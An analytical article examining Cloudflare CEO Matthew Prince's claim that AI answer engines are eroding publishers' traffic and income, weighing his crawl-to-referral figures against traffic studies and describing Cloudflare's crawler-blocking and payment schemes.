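# Matthew Prince's thesis that AI answer engines are breaking the web's business model

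## What Prince argues and the figures he relies on

Matthew Prince is the co-founder and chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and the people and programs that visit them. Since 2024 he has argued that artificial intelligence is taking away the income that pays for original work on the web. His argument concerns answer engines such as ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above Google's links), which answer questions directly instead of only listing links. People who already have the answer seldom visit the site that supplied it. A site without visitors cannot sell advertising or subscriptions, and Prince expects its owner to eventually stop publishing unless the AI companies pay.

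Prince studied English literature at Trinity College in Connecticut, where he edited the student newspaper, and then took degrees in law and business. At Harvard Business School, he and a classmate, Michelle Zatlyn, planned Cloudflare, which launched in 2010. He and his wife have since bought his hometown newspaper, so he also has a small stake in publishing. Cloudflare makes sites load faster and screens out attacks. Prince told Goldman (2024), in *Cloudflare is arming content creators with free weapons*, that it reached "north of 20%" of the web. *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (Brady, 2026) gave a similar share and reported that 80% of the top AI companies were Cloudflare customers.

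This position lets Cloudflare count both the pages an AI company's crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) take from a site and the readers the company sends to it. It also gives Prince a commercial interest in what those counts show. Cloudflare offers publishers tools to block crawlers and hopes to handle payments between publishers and AI companies, and alarm about crawlers helps both businesses.

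Prince says publishers had to persuade him of this thesis. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince About Internet History*, conducted by the analyst Ben Thompson in September 2025, he recalls dismissing publishers as Luddites until Neil Vogel of the publisher Dotdash Meredith and several others told him to pull the data. Digiday's *The accidental guardian* gives the same account, including his eye-rolling.

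### Pages in exchange for visitors

Prince believes that an arrangement that began with Google is ending. In *Content Independence Day*, his 1 July 2025 post on Cloudflare's blog, he describes it as a deal in which sites let Google copy their pages for its search index and Google sent them visitors. Visits that come through a link on another service are called referral traffic. Site owners could show these visitors advertisements, sell them subscriptions, or just enjoy being read. Google supplied much of the technology for this. It bought the advertising firm DoubleClick, built AdSense to place advertisements on other people's sites, and launched Google Analytics so that owners could see who visited.

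Prince told Thompson that the old model, which paid publishers through traffic, had rewarded headlines written to enrage. When Thompson objected that the internet had ruined local newspapers well before AI, Prince agreed that Google's model had never supported local media in the same way. This narrows his thesis, because some of the reporting he fears losing had already disappeared while search was doing well. A newsroom closing in 2026 is therefore not by itself evidence that answer engines are to blame.

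### How the argument grew

Prince argues that AI answers replace links, so fewer people visit the sites behind the answers. In his account, those sites then earn less and their owners stop making original work, which leaves AI systems short of material to learn from and look things up in. He set out the parts of this argument at different times.

In September 2024, Prince was making mainly the last step of his argument, that online information would get worse or disappear behind paywalls if creators had no control over their content. He gave this warning in Cloudflare (2024), the press release for a set of tools that let sites see and refuse AI crawlers, and told Goldman much the same that day. He objected then to copying without permission or payment, mostly for training, and hardly mentioned lost visits.

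At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bernard L. Schwartz Annual Lecture With Matthew Prince of Cloudflare* (2025), on 25 April, Prince said that 75% of Google queries ended without the user leaving Google. He gave the example of a search for the date when his interviewer, the financier David Rubenstein, started his firm, Carlyle. Ten years earlier, that search might have led to a Wikipedia page; now Google prints the date on the results page. Such zero-click searches are central to Prince's case, but accounts of the 75% figure differ. The safer version to use is the narrower one in his July post, which attributes the figure to unnamed researchers and limits it to queries on mobile devices. The Decoder reports him saying that Cloudflare had itself observed 75% of all Google searches ending this way, and estimating that AI Overviews might have raised the share to 90%.

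Answer engines do link to their sources, but Prince argues that readers trust the answer and don't click the links. He was making this point by June 2025, when Axios published *Publishers facing existential threat from AI, Cloudflare CEO says* (2025). A year later, in Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026), he said that people are "not clicking on the footnotes."

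Prince's last point is that AI companies have their own reason to care. He told Stratechery that they need chips, talent and content. He expects chips and talent to become plentiful, since every silicon shortage so far has turned into a glut and students are now flocking to AI. Content is different because somebody has to keep making it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said AI companies don't simply pay for content because none of them can afford to go first. He thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, understood the problem but could not be the only one paying while his rivals took the same pages for free.

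This is the best part of the argument, because it explains how every firm could want new work while none of them funds it. The step from lower income to no work is weaker, because Prince gives no figures for it and plenty of people write without being paid. He does have a partial reply, since he counts the pleasure of being read as part of a visit's value, and an answer engine takes that from unpaid writers too. By September 2026 recognition was bothering him more. He told Brady that he had thought a lot about how creators get paid and too little about how they get recognised, and proposed something like a Nobel Prize of knowledge.

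Prince's argument has most recently expanded to cover visits by bots. Prince and Zatlyn (2025) had already observed in *Cloudflare's 2025 Annual Founders' Letter* that AI agents, programs that act online on a person's behalf, do not click on advertisements. In June 2026, The Washington Times (2026) quoted Prince saying the same of bots in general. By the September 2026 interview described by Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, "Bots don't click on ads" was most of his economic argument, alongside a forecast that bot traffic will far exceed human traffic. His earlier concern was that people would stop visiting sites; the new one is that bots do visit, using a site's bandwidth and servers, but earn it nothing from advertising. Growth in bot traffic does not mean that the human audience has shrunk. The Washington Times notes that people still account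 for most of the time spent online, and time is a better guide than page requests to what an advertiser can buy.

Prince told Thompson that for 95% of users, 95% of the time, an answer is a better interface than a list of links, and that he prefers it "in every possible way." He expects some sites to suffer more than others. Someone who asks an answer engine for the best camera must still buy the camera from a shop, but the reviewer who tested the cameras gets nothing, and a reporter is in the same position as the reviewer. Fortune (2025) reports that two months later he extended his warning to small businesses and brands.

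### The crawl-to-referral ratio

Most of the numbers in Prince's speeches are crawl-to-referral ratios, meaning the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor the company sends back. At the Council he said that Google's ratio had risen from two to six in ten years, and that OpenAI's was 250 and Anthropic's 6,000. In June 2025 he told Axios that the ratios were 18 for Google, 1,500 for OpenAI and 60,000 for Anthropic. Engadget's *Cloudflare CEO says people aren't checking AI chatbots' source links* repeats the June figures and dates the ratios of 6, 250 and 6,000 to six months before, although Prince had presented them as current in April.

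The July post turns the ratios into degrees of difficulty. Compared with the Google of old, Prince writes, a site now finds it almost 10 times harder to get the same traffic from Google, 750 times harder from OpenAI and 30,000 times harder from Anthropic. He does not show the working, but it is only a division of each June ratio by Google's original 2:

- Google: 18 ÷ 2 = 9
- OpenAI: 1,500 ÷ 2 = 750
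- Anthropic: 60,000 ÷ 2 = 30,000

Prince's "three times harder" figure for Google in Masters of Scale's *Blocking AI crawlers to save the internet* comes from the same calculation using the earlier ratio (6 ÷ 2 = 3).

Cloudflare also publishes the ratio through Radar, its public statistics service, and Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) lists the monthly values from January to July 2025. One row of that list has lost its name. It is almost certainly Google's, since the other large search companies all have rows of their own. Set beside Prince's statements, the Radar values look like this:

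| Date | Where the figures appear | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Radar, in Cloudflare | 3.8 | 1,217 | 286,930 |
| April 2025 | Prince at the Council on Foreign Relations | 6 | 250 | 6,000 |
| April 2025 | Radar | 22.5 | 1,200 | 130,330 |
| June 2025 | Prince to Axios, in Engadget | 18 | 1,500 | 60,000 |
| June 2025 | Radar | 13.1 | 1,656 | 71,283 |
| July 2025 | Radar | 5.4 | 1,091 | 38,066 |
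| November 2025 | Prince, in Fortune | 20 | 1,500 | 40,000 |

The two sets of figures roughly agree for June but show different trends. By Prince's figures, Anthropic's ratio became ten times worse in half a year, whereas on Radar it fell by three quarters between January and June and kept falling. His April figures were much lower than Radar's for the same month, by a factor of about four for Google, five for OpenAI and more than twenty for Anthropic, so he does not always choose the most alarming number. But that low starting point made June look like a collapse. Neither of Cloudflare's two posts reconciles the two sets.

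The multipliers also went out of date quickly. With Radar's July values, the same division gives 2.7 for Google, about 550 for OpenAI and about 19,000 for Anthropic, but Prince was still quoting 10, 750 and 30,000 to Thompson in September.

The ratio has a more basic problem that better data would not fix. Suppose a crawler fetches 1,800 pages from a site in one month and its owner sends the site 100 visitors, a ratio of 18. If the crawler fetches 3,600 pages the next month and the same 100 visitors arrive, the ratio rises to 36. In Prince's terms, a visit has become twice as hard to get, even though the site has lost no visitors.

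Prince told the Council that Google's rate of crawling had stayed exactly the same for ten years. If so, a rising ratio of crawls to visits can only mean falling visits, and a move from 2 to 18 would mean that a site had lost 89% of its visitors from Google. Cloudflare's own data for 2025 make a constant crawl rate hard to accept. The Radar ratio for Google rose from 3.8 in January to 22.5 in April, then fell to 5.4 by July. At a steady rate of crawling, the rise would mean that five in every six visits had vanished. Yet when Cloudflare directly counted Google's referrals to a group of news sites, they were only 15% lower in April than in January. News sites may not be typical, but a difference that large suggests that most of the swing in the ratio came from crawling or from the way Cloudflare counts.

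OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratios are hard to compare with Google's because their crawlers do several jobs. Cloudflare classed 80% of AI crawling over the twelve months to July 2025 as training, 18% as search and 2% as fetching pages at a user's request. The old Google ratio compared crawling for a search engine with visits from that search engine. Most AI crawling has no such connection with visits, since collecting a page to train a model doesn't send anyone to it. If OpenAI's crawling followed the average, only 300 of its 1,500 pages per visitor would be comparable with Google's two, making its ratio 150 times Google's instead of 750 times.

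Visits from apps may push the ratio up as well. When someone follows a link in a browser, the browser normally sends the new site a record of where the visitor came from. Phone apps often don't, which leaves no sign that the visitor came from a chatbot. Cloudflare doesn't adjust its monthly figures for this. The undercount could be large, since many people use chatbots through apps, but for OpenAI's true ratio in June to match Google's 18, Cloudflare would have to be missing nearly 99 of every 100 visitors that OpenAI sent.

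The ratio is therefore good evidence that AI companies take far more pages for each visitor they send than search engines did, which supports Prince's complaint about the terms of the exchange. It does not reliably show how much traffic any site has lost, which has to be measured by counting visits.

### Three futures

In the September 2025 interview with Stratechery, Prince described three ways this might end. In the first, nothing replaces the lost income and the world's journalists, academics and researchers, as he put it, starve. He does not expect this, and his own premises also count against it, because companies that depend on new material have a strong reason to start paying before it runs out.

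In the second future, AI companies employ the creators themselves. Prince asked Thompson to imagine Altman announcing his own version of the Associated Press, or buying the research firm Gartner. He pointed out that many journalists are unemployed and that opening a few bureaus would not cost an AI company much. The result would resemble the fifteenth century, when families such as the Medici paid for the work they wanted. He pictured about five such patrons, among them a conservative one, a liberal one, a Chinese one and an Indian one, with the Europeans trying to build their own and failing. He worries less about the creators, who would at least have salaries, than about everybody else. Even wealthy people would probably subscribe to only one system, and would know only what its owner had paid someone to find out. He called this the "Black Mirror" option, after the dystopian television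 series, and Lichtenberg (2025) reports him using the same name at a Fortune conference that month.

Prince is working toward the third future, in which AI companies would share some of their revenue with the people whose work they use, and those people would remain independent of any one buyer.

The list omits a possibility Prince had raised a year earlier, that creators would retreat behind paywalls and live on subscription revenue. Thompson's newsletter does this successfully, but Thompson also pointed out the model's limit. He said his shorter pieces nearly always open by quoting a journalist who collected the news, and somebody has to pay that journalist first.

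## What has happened to publishers' traffic, income and output

The evidence for Prince's argument gets weaker with each step. A randomised experiment covers clicks, and several large counts cover visits. The evidence on income is mostly the accounts of individual companies. A handful of studies cover original work, nearly all of them about sites with unpaid contributors.

### Clicks on Google's results

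The share of searches that end without a click has been rising for a decade. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), a post by a company that sells audience-research software, puts it at about 45% in 2016, 49% in 2019, 60.45% in 2024 and 68.01% in the first four months of 2026. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of American search only in May 2024, so they cannot explain the earlier rise. The rise has since sped up from about two percentage points a year to nearly four. These rates are approximate because the numbers come from three panels of users (Jumpshot's for 2016 and 2019, Datos's for 2024, Similarweb's for 2026), a comparison SparkToro calls "a bit of apples and oranges."

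Prince's 75% is the share of searches that end without the user leaving Google, whereas SparkToro counts a visit to YouTube or Google Maps as a click. The share of searches that lead away from Google must therefore be below SparkToro's 32%, which makes 75% believable for 2026. It was high for April 2025, when Prince applied it to all searches. His estimate of 90% looks wrong even now, because it would require more than two thirds of the clicks SparkToro counts to go to Google's own services. However, SparkToro leaves out searches in Google's phone app, where it expects fewer clicks.

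A search without a click also doesn't always mean that the user got an answer. SparkToro's total includes people who looked at the results and typed a new search, and that group grew by 7.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, which is most of the increase. Some of them were presumably following up a useful answer, but others probably hadn't found what they wanted.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), the full paper on the Pew Research Center's 2025 browsing study, looks at AI Overviews directly. People clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on just 1% of visits to pages that had one, which supports what Prince says about footnotes. The paper makes no causal claim. Google decides which searches get an overview, and some of those searches, such as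 one for somebody's date of birth, might have produced few clicks anyway.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect of overviews on clicks with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension changed nothing for one randomly chosen group. For another group, it removed each overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. When Google produced an overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks on unpaid results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it, so the overview reduced clicks to websites by 38%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches without an overview, as expected if the overviews caused the drop. Reporting later results, Agarwal and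 Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

Google disputes the general picture. Liz Reid, its head of search, has said that total click volume is "relatively stable" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The total can stay stable while clicks per search fall if people search more. If clicks drop from 40 to 32 per hundred searches, a 25% rise in searches makes up the difference. Search Engine Journal points out that only Google can check whether this has happened, and that Google has published no data. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews did not make people search more over two weeks, though that may be too short for habits to change. Clicks could also have shifted from publishers to shops or forums without changing the total.

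Google has also said that the clicks it still sends are better ones. Agarwal and Sen compared people with and without AI overviews and found no difference in how long they stayed on the sites they clicked through to, how often they left immediately, or how highly they rated their searches. The lack of difference in ratings is awkward for Google and for Prince, who thinks an answer is nearly always a better interface than a list of links.

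### Visits to publishers

Chartbeat, which supplies publishers with audience statistics, has the longest run of figures. Its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that pageviews from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. By September 2026 the yearly fall had reached 40%, according to Southern's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (2026). The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives a figure of 33% for more than 2,500 news sites, but this also comes from Chartbeat, so it is not separate confirmation. The search-marketing firm Ahrefs provides better confirmation. Its tracker, cited by SparkToro, covers some 75,000 websites of many kinds and shows that Google's share of their traffic fell by about 22% between June 2025 and May 2026.

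Much of the drop came within a few months. Search supplied 21% of North American publishers' pageviews in the third quarter of 2025, 16% in the fourth and 13% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026). It then barely moved, reaching 12% in the third quarter. A yearly comparison made in autumn 2026 therefore still shows a steep fall, although most of it happened the previous winter. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), an analysis of 53 brands by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, similarly found that click-through rates stopped declining in early 2026, contrary to the agency's own forecast.

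Chartbeat's total is much less alarming. Average weekly pageviews across its network fell from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, or about 6%, and 2024 was a year of major elections. Chatbots did not fill the gap, since they still supplied less than 1% of pageviews. The growth came from three other places:

- direct visits, which Southern reports as growing by September 2026
- internal traffic, where a reader moves from one page of a site to another, up from about 38% of pageviews in 2024 to 41% at news and media sites
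- "dark social," visits that arrive from emails, apps and messages without a record of their origin, up from 7% to 10%

The second item makes the steady total less reassuring than Chartbeat suggests. A reader who opens another page adds a pageview but not a visit, so pageviews can hold steady while the number of visitors falls. The third item probably includes some people who came from chatbot apps.

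Visits to leading US news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to Similarweb data used in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). The US held a presidential election in November 2024, so the comparison probably overstates the decline.

Small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Chartbeat reports that search traffic fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily pageviews, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at those with more than 100,000. Chartbeat labels these declines as yearly, but VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, says they cover two years.

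Publishers' associations have reported smaller losses from an earlier period. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, describes a study for the Association of Online Publishers covering eight large British groups and 10.8 billion pageviews. Referrals from Google Search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The headline forecast assumes the same percentage fall in each of ten quarters, which would leave 48% of the original traffic (0.929¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). Two quarters of data are too few to distinguish a trend from seasonal variation, so the forecast had little support. It was not extreme, however, since losing 7.1% a quarter amounts to about 25% in a year, which is less than Chartbeat has recorded. In the United States, the trade body Digital Content Next surveyed 19 members over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Digiday reported that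 their median loss of Google referrals was 10% compared with the year before, with news brands losing 7% and other brands 14%.

The largest drop cited comes from DMG Media, owner of the *Daily Mail*, which told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates (the share of people shown a link who click it) had fallen by as much as 89%. That figure is the worst case and does not mean that DMG Media lost 89% of its visitors.

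Publishers are also losing readers for reasons other than AI. By July 2025, direct visits had fallen to 11.5% of news publishers' traffic from a pandemic-era high of 16.3%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) concludes from the loss of these habitual readers that AI is not the root cause of publishers' trouble. Many of them have gone to video. The Reuters Institute found that 34% of the people it surveyed use YouTube for news, 26% Instagram and 20% TikTok. The move to video explains the slow loss of loyal readers better than it explains the sudden fall in visits from Google, which came mostly after July 2025.

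### Why the causal estimate is so much lower

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimate that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search traffic by only about 5%. They compared search-engine visits to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles, then did the same for English and French. Google introduced overviews by default in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until early 2025, so the German and French versions show roughly what would have happened without overviews.

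| Version of the articles | Monthly search visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

The English articles lost almost 16% of their visits, but AI Overviews can't account for all of that, because the German articles lost 10.8% and few of their readers had overviews. Something else, possibly the time of year, was reducing visits in both languages. Dividing the 84.3% of visits that the English articles kept by the 89.2% that the German ones kept gives 94.5%, a fall of 5.45% relative to German. The same calculation with French gives a fall of 4.82%.

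Chartbeat's 40% is a before-and-after figure, so it includes the effects of AI Overviews and of any changes in the news, in Google's ranking of sites or in where people look for information.

The Wikipedia estimate of a 5% loss, by contrast, understates the effect of an overview when one appears, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews on only some searches. A rough calculation shows that the estimate is compatible with Agarwal and Sen's 38%. Pew found overviews on 18% of searches in 2025, and Agarwal and Sen found them on 42% in early 2026. If 40% of readers are in the United States and each overview reduces clicks by 38%, the expected loss for English Wikipedia is 2.7% at the lower rate (0.40 × 0.18 × 0.38) and 6.4% at the higher.

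The data stop in December 2024, before AI Mode existed and before the worst of the losses that Chartbeat counted. The method also cancels out anything that affected every language equally. If Germans were switching from Google to ChatGPT as fast as Americans were, the estimate leaves out the resulting loss, which is the kind Prince has in mind.

The estimate is fairly robust but not certain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant drop when they tested a false launch date of March 2024 for overviews. But the German result is secure only if any unrelated drift between the languages after May was no more than 40% of the largest drift before May. Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a figure of about 15%, which seems to come from an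 earlier draft of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study.

The experiment allows a rough estimate for websites in general. If overviews appear on 42% of searches and remove 38% of the clicks from them, they remove about 16% of all clicks, assuming those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks on average as the rest. The fall in Chartbeat's data is more than twice as large and happened in a single year, when many overviews were already in place. AI Overviews are proven to reduce visits, but they probably did not cause most of the recent fall. AI Mode was also an unlikely cause as of early 2026, when SparkToro found that only 0.34% of searches reached it. Some of the remaining fall may come from people asking chatbots instead of Google, but no one has separated that effect from the other causes.

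### Income and original work

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also estimate what lost visits would be worth to a site that carries advertising. At $8.99 to $30.81 per thousand page views, each visit would earn about one to three cents. The 100 million monthly visits that they think Wikipedia lost would earn such a site between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month. A publisher would also lose subscriptions and shopping commissions from some of those visitors.

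Some companies have been hurt badly. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025 and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic." Flynn and Fischer describe layoffs and mergers across digital publishing. Business Insider's figures start seven months before ChatGPT launched and two years before AI Overviews, so AI cannot be responsible for the whole decline. Struggling companies also attract more coverage than those that are getting by, so they are a poor guide to the industry's total income.

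Publishers are trying to keep their income from falling as fast as their traffic. The Verge has put more effort into subscriptions, podcasts and newsletters, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). VandeHei, who co-founded Axios, recommends newsletters and events for the same reason. Meanwhile, Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the quarter when the eight British groups lost 7.1% of their Google referrals, and Google now sells advertisements alongside AI Overviews.

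Findings on the last step in Prince's argument, that creators will stop creating, differ from site to site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review several studies. After ChatGPT's launch, people posted fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost readers, and there is weaker evidence that volunteers edited them less. On Reddit, which Google's overviews cite often, the number of comments and commenters rose.

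Even the decline at Stack Overflow doesn't quite fit Prince's account. He expects people to stop writing because they no longer earn money or recognition, whereas a programmer who asks ChatGPT doesn't need to post the question. The public record of questions and answers shrinks either way. None of these sites pays its contributors, so they are weak evidence of whether newspapers are publishing less reporting.

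Counting web pages would not show whether people are contributing less original work, because AI makes pages easy to produce and the web could keep growing regardless. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the web pages it sampled and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch, according to *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (Southern, 2026).

Prince's second future, in which AI companies employ the creators, would show up in hiring and acquisitions. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on Cloudflare's blog, lists more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but these pay for content and don't make its creators employees of the AI companies.

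### The bot-traffic forecasts

Bot traffic passed human traffic sooner than Prince forecast. At a conference in November 2025 he said this would happen in the second half of 2027, and in March 2026 he moved the date to the first half of 2027. Bots overtook people in May 2026. On 3 June he published Radar figures showing that bots made 57.4% of requests for web content. He now expects a thousand times as much bot traffic as human traffic by about 2031, though Rijo reports that he also said all his predictions on this subject had been wrong.

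Bots' share of web requests can rise without any fall in human traffic. If people and bots each make 1,000 requests in one month, and bots then make 1,350 while people still make 1,000, the bots' share rises from 50% to 57.4%. Prince accepts this, since his forecast for 2031 does not depend on a fall in human traffic. Weiss and colleagues give a more relevant figure, a decline in human traffic of as much as 40% in under a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of website. They do not name the categories or give an average.

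The widely repeated claim that crawlers collecting training data made up 50.6% of all traffic is mistaken. Rijo gives that figure and another 10.7% for search bots, which add up to 61.3%, more than the 57.4% that all bots accounted for. Weiss and colleagues report that training made up 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, and the 50.6% is almost certainly a share of crawler requests too. If so, training crawlers made at most 29% of all traffic (50.6% of 57.4%), and probably much less, because many bots are not crawlers.

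## How Prince proposes that AI companies pay creators

Prince wants AI companies to share their revenue with independent creators, but they will do so only if they have a reason to pay. He told Stratechery that "all markets require scarcity" and that Google had taught everyone to expect web pages for free, so his first step was to make pages harder to get.

### Making content scarce

Since 2024, site owners on Cloudflare's network had been able to block AI crawlers if they chose to. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare made blocking the default for new sites. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* describes the default as covering all AI crawlers, but Prince told Thompson that Cloudflare had blocked crawling for training but not the crawling that supports search and live answers. The default therefore missed much of what Prince objects to. His main complaint is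 about answers that replace visits, and an answer engine could still fetch a page and summarise it.

Thompson doubted that blocking could create scarcity, because text can be copied endlessly and a block works only if enough sites take part. If 45% of them hold out for money, he said, the other 55% "just run the table."

Prince replied with the example of Reddit, which shut out bots, including Google's, until their owners paid. Google and OpenAI both signed deals, which Prince, citing Reddit's public filings, said brought in $120 million in 2024. He added that Reddit and the full archive of *The New York Times* hold about the same amount of text "within an order of magnitude," yet Reddit was paid seven times as much, which implies about $17 million for the *Times*. He argued that a second good newspaper adds little to a model that already has one, because both report the same facts, while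 nobody else has Reddit's conversations.

Reddit's deals show that AI companies will pay for text they can't find elsewhere. But Prince's explanation also supports Thompson's case, because if ten newspapers cover an event and nine block crawlers, an AI company can take the facts from the tenth. The comparison with the *Times* is also loose, since "within an order of magnitude" could mean that one archive is nearly ten times the size of the other, and Reddit may simply have had more text to sell.

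### Pay per crawl

Cloudflare launched its first payment scheme, pay per crawl, on the same day as the default block. A site owner decides whether each crawler gets in free, stays out or pays. Payment relies on HTTP 402, the web's "payment required" status code, which has existed since the 1990s but which almost nobody used. A sale has four steps:

1. The crawler asks for a page.
2. Cloudflare, which sits between the crawler and the site, returns a 402 code and a price instead of the page.
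3. The crawler asks again, this time agreeing to the price.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's owner and passes the money to the site.

A crawler can shorten this process by including in its first request the most its owner will pay, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If the site's price is within that limit, the crawler receives the page immediately. Cloudflare also verifies each crawler's identity cryptographically so that an impostor can't use another company's account.

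The scheme depends on AI companies signing up. Cloudflare explained at the launch that charging a crawler whose owner has no billing arrangement in effect blocks it. Plagiarism Today's *Cloudflare Launches Tool to Monetize AI Crawlers* (2025) warned that Cloudflare could "only lay the pavement; it can't make anyone drive on it." Cloudflare found sellers easily, and EMARKETER lists Condé Nast, *TIME*, the Associated Press, *Adweek* and *Fortune* among the first. But the scheme was still in private beta in December 2025, when Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced a directory of charging sites for crawlers to consult.

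A fee per fetch also measures a page's value badly. In *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 post on Cloudflare's blog, Conroy points out that a crawler might fetch one page once and use it in thousands of answers, but fetch another repeatedly and never use it. At one cent a fetch, the first page would earn one cent, while 1,000 fetches of the unused page would earn $10.

The $10 probably wouldn't last either. Conroy says that more than half of legitimate bots' crawling goes to pages that haven't changed since the previous visit. An AI company that had to pay for those visits would have good reason to keep its old copy, so charging per fetch would reduce the number of fetches.

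### The Monetization Gateway

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a broader version of the same idea. The Monetization Gateway lets a site charge any visitor for any resource, such as a web page, a dataset or a single use of an online tool. Lohe (2026), in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, writes that buyers can get access by paying, without registering first.

VAR/LOG/CZ's *Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026), a post on a Czech developer's blog, describes the exchange. An AI agent makes an ordinary request, and Cloudflare replies with a 402 code, a price and the address of the seller's digital wallet. The agent signs a payment authorisation and resends the request with it attached. Cloudflare checks the authorisation before passing the request to the site. After the site responds, the payment settles and the agent receives what it bought.

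Buyers pay in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. Card payments don't suit this market because the fee would exceed the price of a purchase that costs a fraction of a cent. Sellers can charge between $0.001 and $100 per request. They can set the price in advance, or have the agent authorise a maximum and then charge for what it used. They can also let people in free and charge only bots.

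The Gateway entered a closed beta on 30 September 2026, open only to American buyers and sellers. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Cloudflare plans to make it widely available by early 2027. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names sellers including the search company Ceramic.ai, Stocktwits, which sells data on what investors are saying about shares, and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, which sells the use of AI models. VAR/LOG/CZ adds API2PDF, a document converter. API2PDF used to ask new users to register and later to enter a card, and Cloudflare says more than half of API2PDF's potential customers gave up.

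These businesses sell services, which suit the Gateway because customers must pay again for each new search or converted document. But an AI company can buy an article once and use it indefinitely. Cloudflare accepts this and directs owners of reusable content to pay-per-use instead. VAR/LOG/CZ concludes that the Gateway is the wrong tool for an ordinary blog or news site. It also notes that stablecoins bring legal and accounting complications and that Cloudflare has not said what commission it will take.

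### Pay per use

Pay per use is meant to address the problem that an AI company can fetch an article once and use it for years. It entered beta on the same day as the Gateway. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), an AI company reports when it uses a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills the company, pays the publisher and gives the publisher a record of the uses.

Cloudflare had started testing the idea in July with two buyers, each with a different definition of a purchase. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results, and shows them which queries led there and how high their pages ranked. You.com, another AI search company, lets an agent buy individual pieces of premium content as it needs them.

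PPC Land reports that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either trial and does not decide what a use is worth. Under pay per crawl, the publisher set the price. Now AI companies offer their own payment models and publishers choose whether to join, so the buyers have gained considerable power over the terms.

The AI companies that buy content also count how often they use it. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, describes the scheme as paying for the uses "that buyers report." Cloudflare can count crawls itself because they cross its network, but AI companies generate answers on their own servers. A company that reported only 600 of every 1,000 uses would cut its bill by 40%, and the publisher would struggle to notice. Publishers could ask an answer engine test questions and check whether it cites their pages, which might expose widespread underreporting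 in a public product but wouldn't reveal what agents read while working privately for a customer.

A model can repeat a fact it learned in training without looking anything up, so even an AI company that reports honestly may have no use to report. Blocking training crawlers helps with pages published from now on, but not with those AI companies have already copied.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a visit earns a publisher one to three cents in advertising. An AI company would have to pay about that much for each answer that replaces a visit for the publisher to break even. If the question would never have brought a visitor, any payment leaves the publisher better off.

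### One dollar per user

Prince has also suggested a way to raise money without pricing individual pages or uses. Each AI company would pay $1 a year for every monthly active user into a pool for creators, so start-ups would pay much less than giants. He told Thompson that this would raise about $10 billion a year. He estimated that the whole web outside closed platforms such as Facebook and TikTok earns the same amount from advertising each year, so the pool would "entirely replace" that revenue.

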